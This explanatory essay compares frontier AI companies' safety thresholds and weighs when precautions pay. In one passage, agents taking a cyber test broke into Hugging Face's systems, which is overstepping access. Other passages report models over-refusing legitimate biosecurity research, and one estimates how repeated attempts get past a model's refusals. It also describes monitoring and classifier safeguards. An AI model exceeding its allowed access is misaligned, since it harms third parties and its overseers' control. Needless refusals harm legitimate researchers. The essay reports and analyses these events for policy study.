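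OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified them.

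In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal.

Anthropic calls its biological and chemical thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company mitigates it. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels in some fields to spot less extreme risks sooner.

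| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (biology and chemistry) | High: meaningful help for a novice with basic relevant training to create a known threat | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model and its tools can make one without people | No threshold |
| Anthropic (biology and chemistry) | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them | CB-2: novel weapons | No threshold in 2025 |
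| Google DeepMind (all misuse) | Tracked level: less extreme risks | Critical level: severe harm | Critical level for harmful manipulation |

OpenAI decides whether a model meets its High capability threshold in biology by comparing the help it gives against what the tools available in 2021 could provide. This fixed baseline prevents a model from looking harmless just because the previous year's model already gave the same help.

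The thresholds still depend heavily on judgement because "meaningful" and "significant" have no agreed size. At OpenAI, an internal group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

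### Where persuasion fits

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023. It dropped the category in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI explained that its framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To qualify for tracking, a harm must also be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of trust in institutions would be unlikely to meet those conditions. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules against political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

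Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had thought that including persuasion was one of the best features of the first version, because other companies' frameworks left it out.

European regulation has since brought the subject back. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the code, covers all four. It sets three tiers of risk for each of the first three but none for manipulation. OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better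 than testing before it.

The experiments on persuasion partly support OpenAI's position, because a persuasion score doesn't measure how many people a model will reach or whether it will harm them. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services, and no company would see how people used a persuasive open-weight model like the one Hackenburg and colleagues trained. And as long as there is no threshold, even an alarming test result doesn't commit OpenAI to doing anything.

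Google DeepMind does have a threshold, which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, so that misuse could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2026) also calls this level exploratory. The threshold would be hard to apply to the existing evidence because nobody knows how many points on a 100-point opinion scale amount to severe harm.

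### Biology in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3, before establishing that the model needed them. The gain in the company's own planning trial was too large to ignore, but the trial didn't show that anyone could carry out the plans. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's explanation that capability evaluations are "inherently challenging" and take longer as a model approaches a threshold.

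OpenAI took similar steps in June 2025, when its models were approaching High capability in biology. It has since described its general practice in its governance framework, which has been to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence.

This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the company adds safeguards unless somebody can show that a model is not dangerous, instead of waiting for somebody to show that it is. The reason is that high test scores prove little, and a company that waits for a trial could release several more models before the result arrives.

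The laboratory trial that began a month after the release of Claude Opus 4 found no significant advantage for novices with AI. The precaution could still have been right, just as it can be right to insure a house that never burns down. It was a mistake only if the chance of serious uplift, as it looked in May 2025, was too small to justify it.

### GPT-6 Astra in 2026

The second decision moved from suspicion to confirmation in under four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It immediately restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, extended monitoring to all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal uses that did not meet the new security requirements.

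OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes later testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the flaws might have been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

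In expert-led assessments, the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release, but at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to talk it into disallowed cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Refusals are therefore only the first layer of protection, and OpenAI also runs classifiers that look for cyber abuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

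An agent can attack a real browser in a test environment within days, and the attack either works or fails. In biology, by contrast, no published trial has yet established whether 2025 models had crossed the threshold that prompted the precautions, and a company that treats a model as dangerous until proven otherwise may have to keep doing so for years.

### When precaution pays

A simple rule shows how much evidence a precaution needs. Suppose it costs *C* and, if the model does give serious uplift, averts a loss of *L*. If *p* is the probability of serious uplift, the precaution pays on average when

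*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

With invented numbers, a precaution that costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 50 pays whenever the probability is above 1/50, or 2%.

A trial changes *p*. Let *m* be the chance of a null result if the uplift is serious, and *n* the chance of one if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of serious uplift after a null result is

*p*′ = (*p* × *m*) / [*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *n*]

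Suppose an official starts at 30%, and a trial would give a null result 30% of the time if uplift were serious and 90% of the time if not. After a null result the probability is

(0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.72 = 12.5%

The trial should lower the official's estimate of the probability by more than half, to 12.5%. That is still more than six times the break-even point of 2%, so the precaution is still worth taking. Two people can agree completely on what a trial showed and what to do next, even if one calls the result reassuring and the other calls the risk unacceptable.

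Some changes to the inputs reverse the decision.

| What changes | Probability after the null result | Break-even probability | Does precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% | 2% | Yes |
| The official starts at 5% instead of 30% | 1.7% | 2% | No |
| The trial would miss serious uplift only 4% of the time | 1.9% | 2% | No |
| Three independent trials all give null results | 1.6% | 2% | No |
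| The precaution costs 8 units | 12.5% | 16% | No |
| The precaution averts only 5 units of loss | 12.5% | 20% | No |

The last row usually gets too little attention. A filter that attackers can easily evade prevents little harm, however dangerous the model is, so evidence about safeguards can matter as much as evidence about uplift.

Active Site's laboratory trial shows how the definition of "serious" affects the update. If AI had doubled novices' success rate on the core tasks, the trial would have given a null result about 61% of the time. With no effect, it would have done so 95% of the time. Someone who gave a doubling a 30% chance before the trial should therefore give it about 22% afterwards. If only a tripling counts as serious, the same 30% falls to about 8%, because the trial would have missed a tripling only about 20% of the time. These figures use only the fact that the result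 was null. The AI group did slightly worse than the other group, which is stronger evidence against a large effect than a positive result just short of statistical significance would have been.

One objection is that a large enough *L* justifies the precaution almost regardless of the probability. If *L* is set at 50,000, a probability of 0.002% is enough, and no feasible trial could bring the estimated probability that low. Estimates of the loss therefore need as much scrutiny as estimates of the probability. A government also has many possible precautions and a limited budget, so it should ask which of them averts the most loss for the money, as well as whether each one passes the test.

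The answer also depends on who bears the losses. A company bears most of the cost of delaying a model, while most of the victims of an attack would be people outside the company. If the company expected to suffer only 2 of the 50 units of loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, its private break-even point would be 50%. It would then refuse a precaution that is well worth taking for everyone else. This is an argument for setting thresholds in public, or in law, before anyone knows which model will cross them.

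### When estimates are too low

When a developer underestimates a capability, its safeguards usually aren't ready. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The company suspected that Astra had reached Critical by 7 August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework. Meanwhile, engineers were rebuilding the company's research systems, with what OpenAI called "great cost and delays".

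An incident in July had prompted that work. OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored the uses of its models that it considered riskiest, and not every training or test run in which a model used tools. Based on later tests, the company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, it already had the protection but had underestimated how widely it was needed.

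OpenAI then stopped running models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. A company that adds a safeguard in an emergency may have to stop far more work than one that built it in advance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes protections for every stage from research to release.

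OpenAI could correct its mistake because the models ran on its own computers, but the developer of an open-weight model can't. Suppose a late safeguard leaves a hosted model exposed for three months, while people use an open-weight model for three years. If harm builds up at the same steady rate in both cases, the error about the open-weight model does twelve times as much harm. In the earlier example, the break-even probability would fall from 2% to about 0.17%. The true figure would be higher, because withholding the weights also does more harm than adding a filter, since researchers and small companies lose a model they could have adapted.

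The UK AI Security Institute's fraud tests and the NCSC's reports of attackers using cheap open models already provide some evidence of this harm. The developers of those models cannot recall the versions they have released, though they can improve the next ones.

### When estimates are too high

Unnecessary precautions mostly hinder people doing legitimate work. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested whether agents built on seven models could choose and run specialist biology software. The leading closed models often refused or had their answers blocked, particularly when a task involved viral proteins. Some of the questions were deliberately risky, so the filters were arguably working as designed, but they stopped biosecurity researchers who were trying to measure that same risk.

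Some wrongful refusals are almost inevitable when malicious users are rare. Suppose 10 requests in a million come from would-be attackers, and a very good filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of the rest. It would stop nine or ten dangerous requests and about 1,000 innocent ones, so about 99% of its refusals would be wrongful. That may be justified if each dangerous request could contribute to a pandemic, but the refusals achieve nothing if the model could not really have helped the attackers.

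OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warned that they might interrupt defensive security work. Each false alarm in that work delays someone trying to fix a flaw. Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use, an expense that a company will accept for a dangerous model but that is wasted if the model is harmless.

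Exaggerated fears can also lead organisations to spend money on the wrong defences. The FBI recorded no surge in phishing in 2023, despite years of warnings about AI-written emails. The AI-driven attacks the NCSC has described exploit old and simple weaknesses. An organisation that bought protection against exotic AI attacks before fixing those weaknesses would have spent its budget badly, even though the attackers used AI.

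Warnings about fabricated content can cause some of the harm they describe. If alarming news stories convince viewers that fakes are common, viewers have reason to doubt genuine recordings too. That doubt benefits a politician caught on a genuine recording, even if nobody makes another fake. Surveys from the 2026 midterms found plenty of worry about deepfakes, but nobody has shown how much that worry leads people to disbelieve things that are true.

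A warning that seems to have been wrong also makes the next one less persuasive. Some critics already suspect AI companies of exaggerating dangers to make their models look powerful, and forecasters may have overcorrected after Active Site's null result. A company that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a danger should therefore say exactly that. If it claims to have found the danger and a trial then produces a null result, people may discount its warning about a later model that is dangerous.

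### Judging a model against its competitors

Companies can also weaken precautions by changing what they compare a model with. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

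If attackers can already get the same help from another, riskier model, one company's refusals may annoy its customers without protecting anyone. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both.

The life-science platform that passed requests Claude refused to a more permissive competitor is relevant to all three conditions. Its operators clearly knew about the alternative and could switch to it very easily, which supports the companies' reasoning. But they also kept using Claude for whatever it would still do. The two models together were more useful to them than the permissive one alone, so relaxing Claude's safeguards could still have added to the risk.

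The comparison is also hard to make. Companies struggle to assess their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and they know much less about a competitor's hidden safeguards. A company under commercial pressure also has reason to overestimate the danger of a competitor's model and underestimate its safeguards.

Even with perfect comparisons, the total risk could rise. Suppose each company may relax its safeguards whenever doing so raises the overall risk by no more than 5%. No single decision looks reckless, but fifteen in a row would more than double the risk, since 1.05¹⁵ is about 2.1. The same "boiling frog" problem arises when a company compares each model only with its last one. Risk could rise faster if one careless developer prompted all the others to relax at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits the damage, but the least careful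 company would still roughly determine how protective the others are.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people. The analogy fits accidents, such as dangerous health advice, where the number of victims grows with the number of people using unsafe models. It fits misuse less well, because an attacker can use a company's model to harm people who never used it, whereas passengers are only at risk from the airline they fly with. For misuse, a fixed baseline like OpenAI's 2021 tools at least keeps the accumulated increase in risk visible, even if a company then decides it cannot reduce that risk alone.

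### Preparations that suit a range of estimates

Some precautions are worth taking whether the true probability of serious uplift is 2% or 30%, because they are cheap, easy to adjust or useful for other reasons. RAND published a strategy of this kind in August 2026, designed for biological events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, said in a RAND podcast (2026) that it combines nine measures because an attacker might get around any one of them.

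If each of nine independent layers had a 20% chance of stopping an attack, together they would stop about 87% of attacks. If the designers had overestimated this and the true chance was 10%, the nine would still stop about 61%. The layers are unlikely to be fully independent, because an attacker who can evade one may be good at evading others. Even so, a plan with many layers depends less on any single estimate than a plan that relies entirely on a chatbot's refusals.

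Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the better-known layers of defense. Companies that make DNA check whether an order matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening applies when an attacker tries to obtain physical material, so it helps no matter which AI model the attacker used, or whether they used one at all. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends that suppliers also examine metadata and audit logs before they make the DNA. It also recommends better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment.

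CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that screening against fixed lists of known threats will not be enough once AI lets people easily design new organisms, though it considers this well beyond current AI systems. Lee and colleagues tested an early form of the problem by having agents use a protein-design model to produce new versions of existing proteins, a technique that could help someone disguise a dangerous one. The agents succeeded only some of the time. Screening companies therefore have a reason to start checking what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, and they have some time to make that change.

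The case for disease surveillance depends even less on estimates of how much AI helps attackers. Guerra notes that the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people though no one designed it, and that future pandemics could come from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. If a surveillance system costs 1 unit and is expected to avert 3 units of loss from natural outbreaks, it is worth funding even if AI gives attackers no help. Any protection against AI-assisted attacks is an additional benefit. Fixing old weaknesses in computer networks is similarly useful because it stops attackers whether or not they use AI.

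Vetted access is meant to reduce the burden of precautions instead. OpenAI plans to expand defenders' access to Astra's advanced cyber functions through a programme called Daybreak Blue, while the general public gets a more restricted version. Letting legitimate specialists through lowers *C* in the decision rule, which makes a precaution worthwhile at a lower probability of serious uplift. A similar programme for biology could have spared the RAND researchers many of the refusals they received.

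Vetting is better at establishing who people are than what they intend. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001 worked in biodefence and would probably have passed any reasonable check. Trained people may also gain more from a model than novices do, so a programme that admits experts gives the most capable version to the users who could do the most with it. A provider can reduce that risk by continuing to monitor vetted users and giving each only the functions their work requires.
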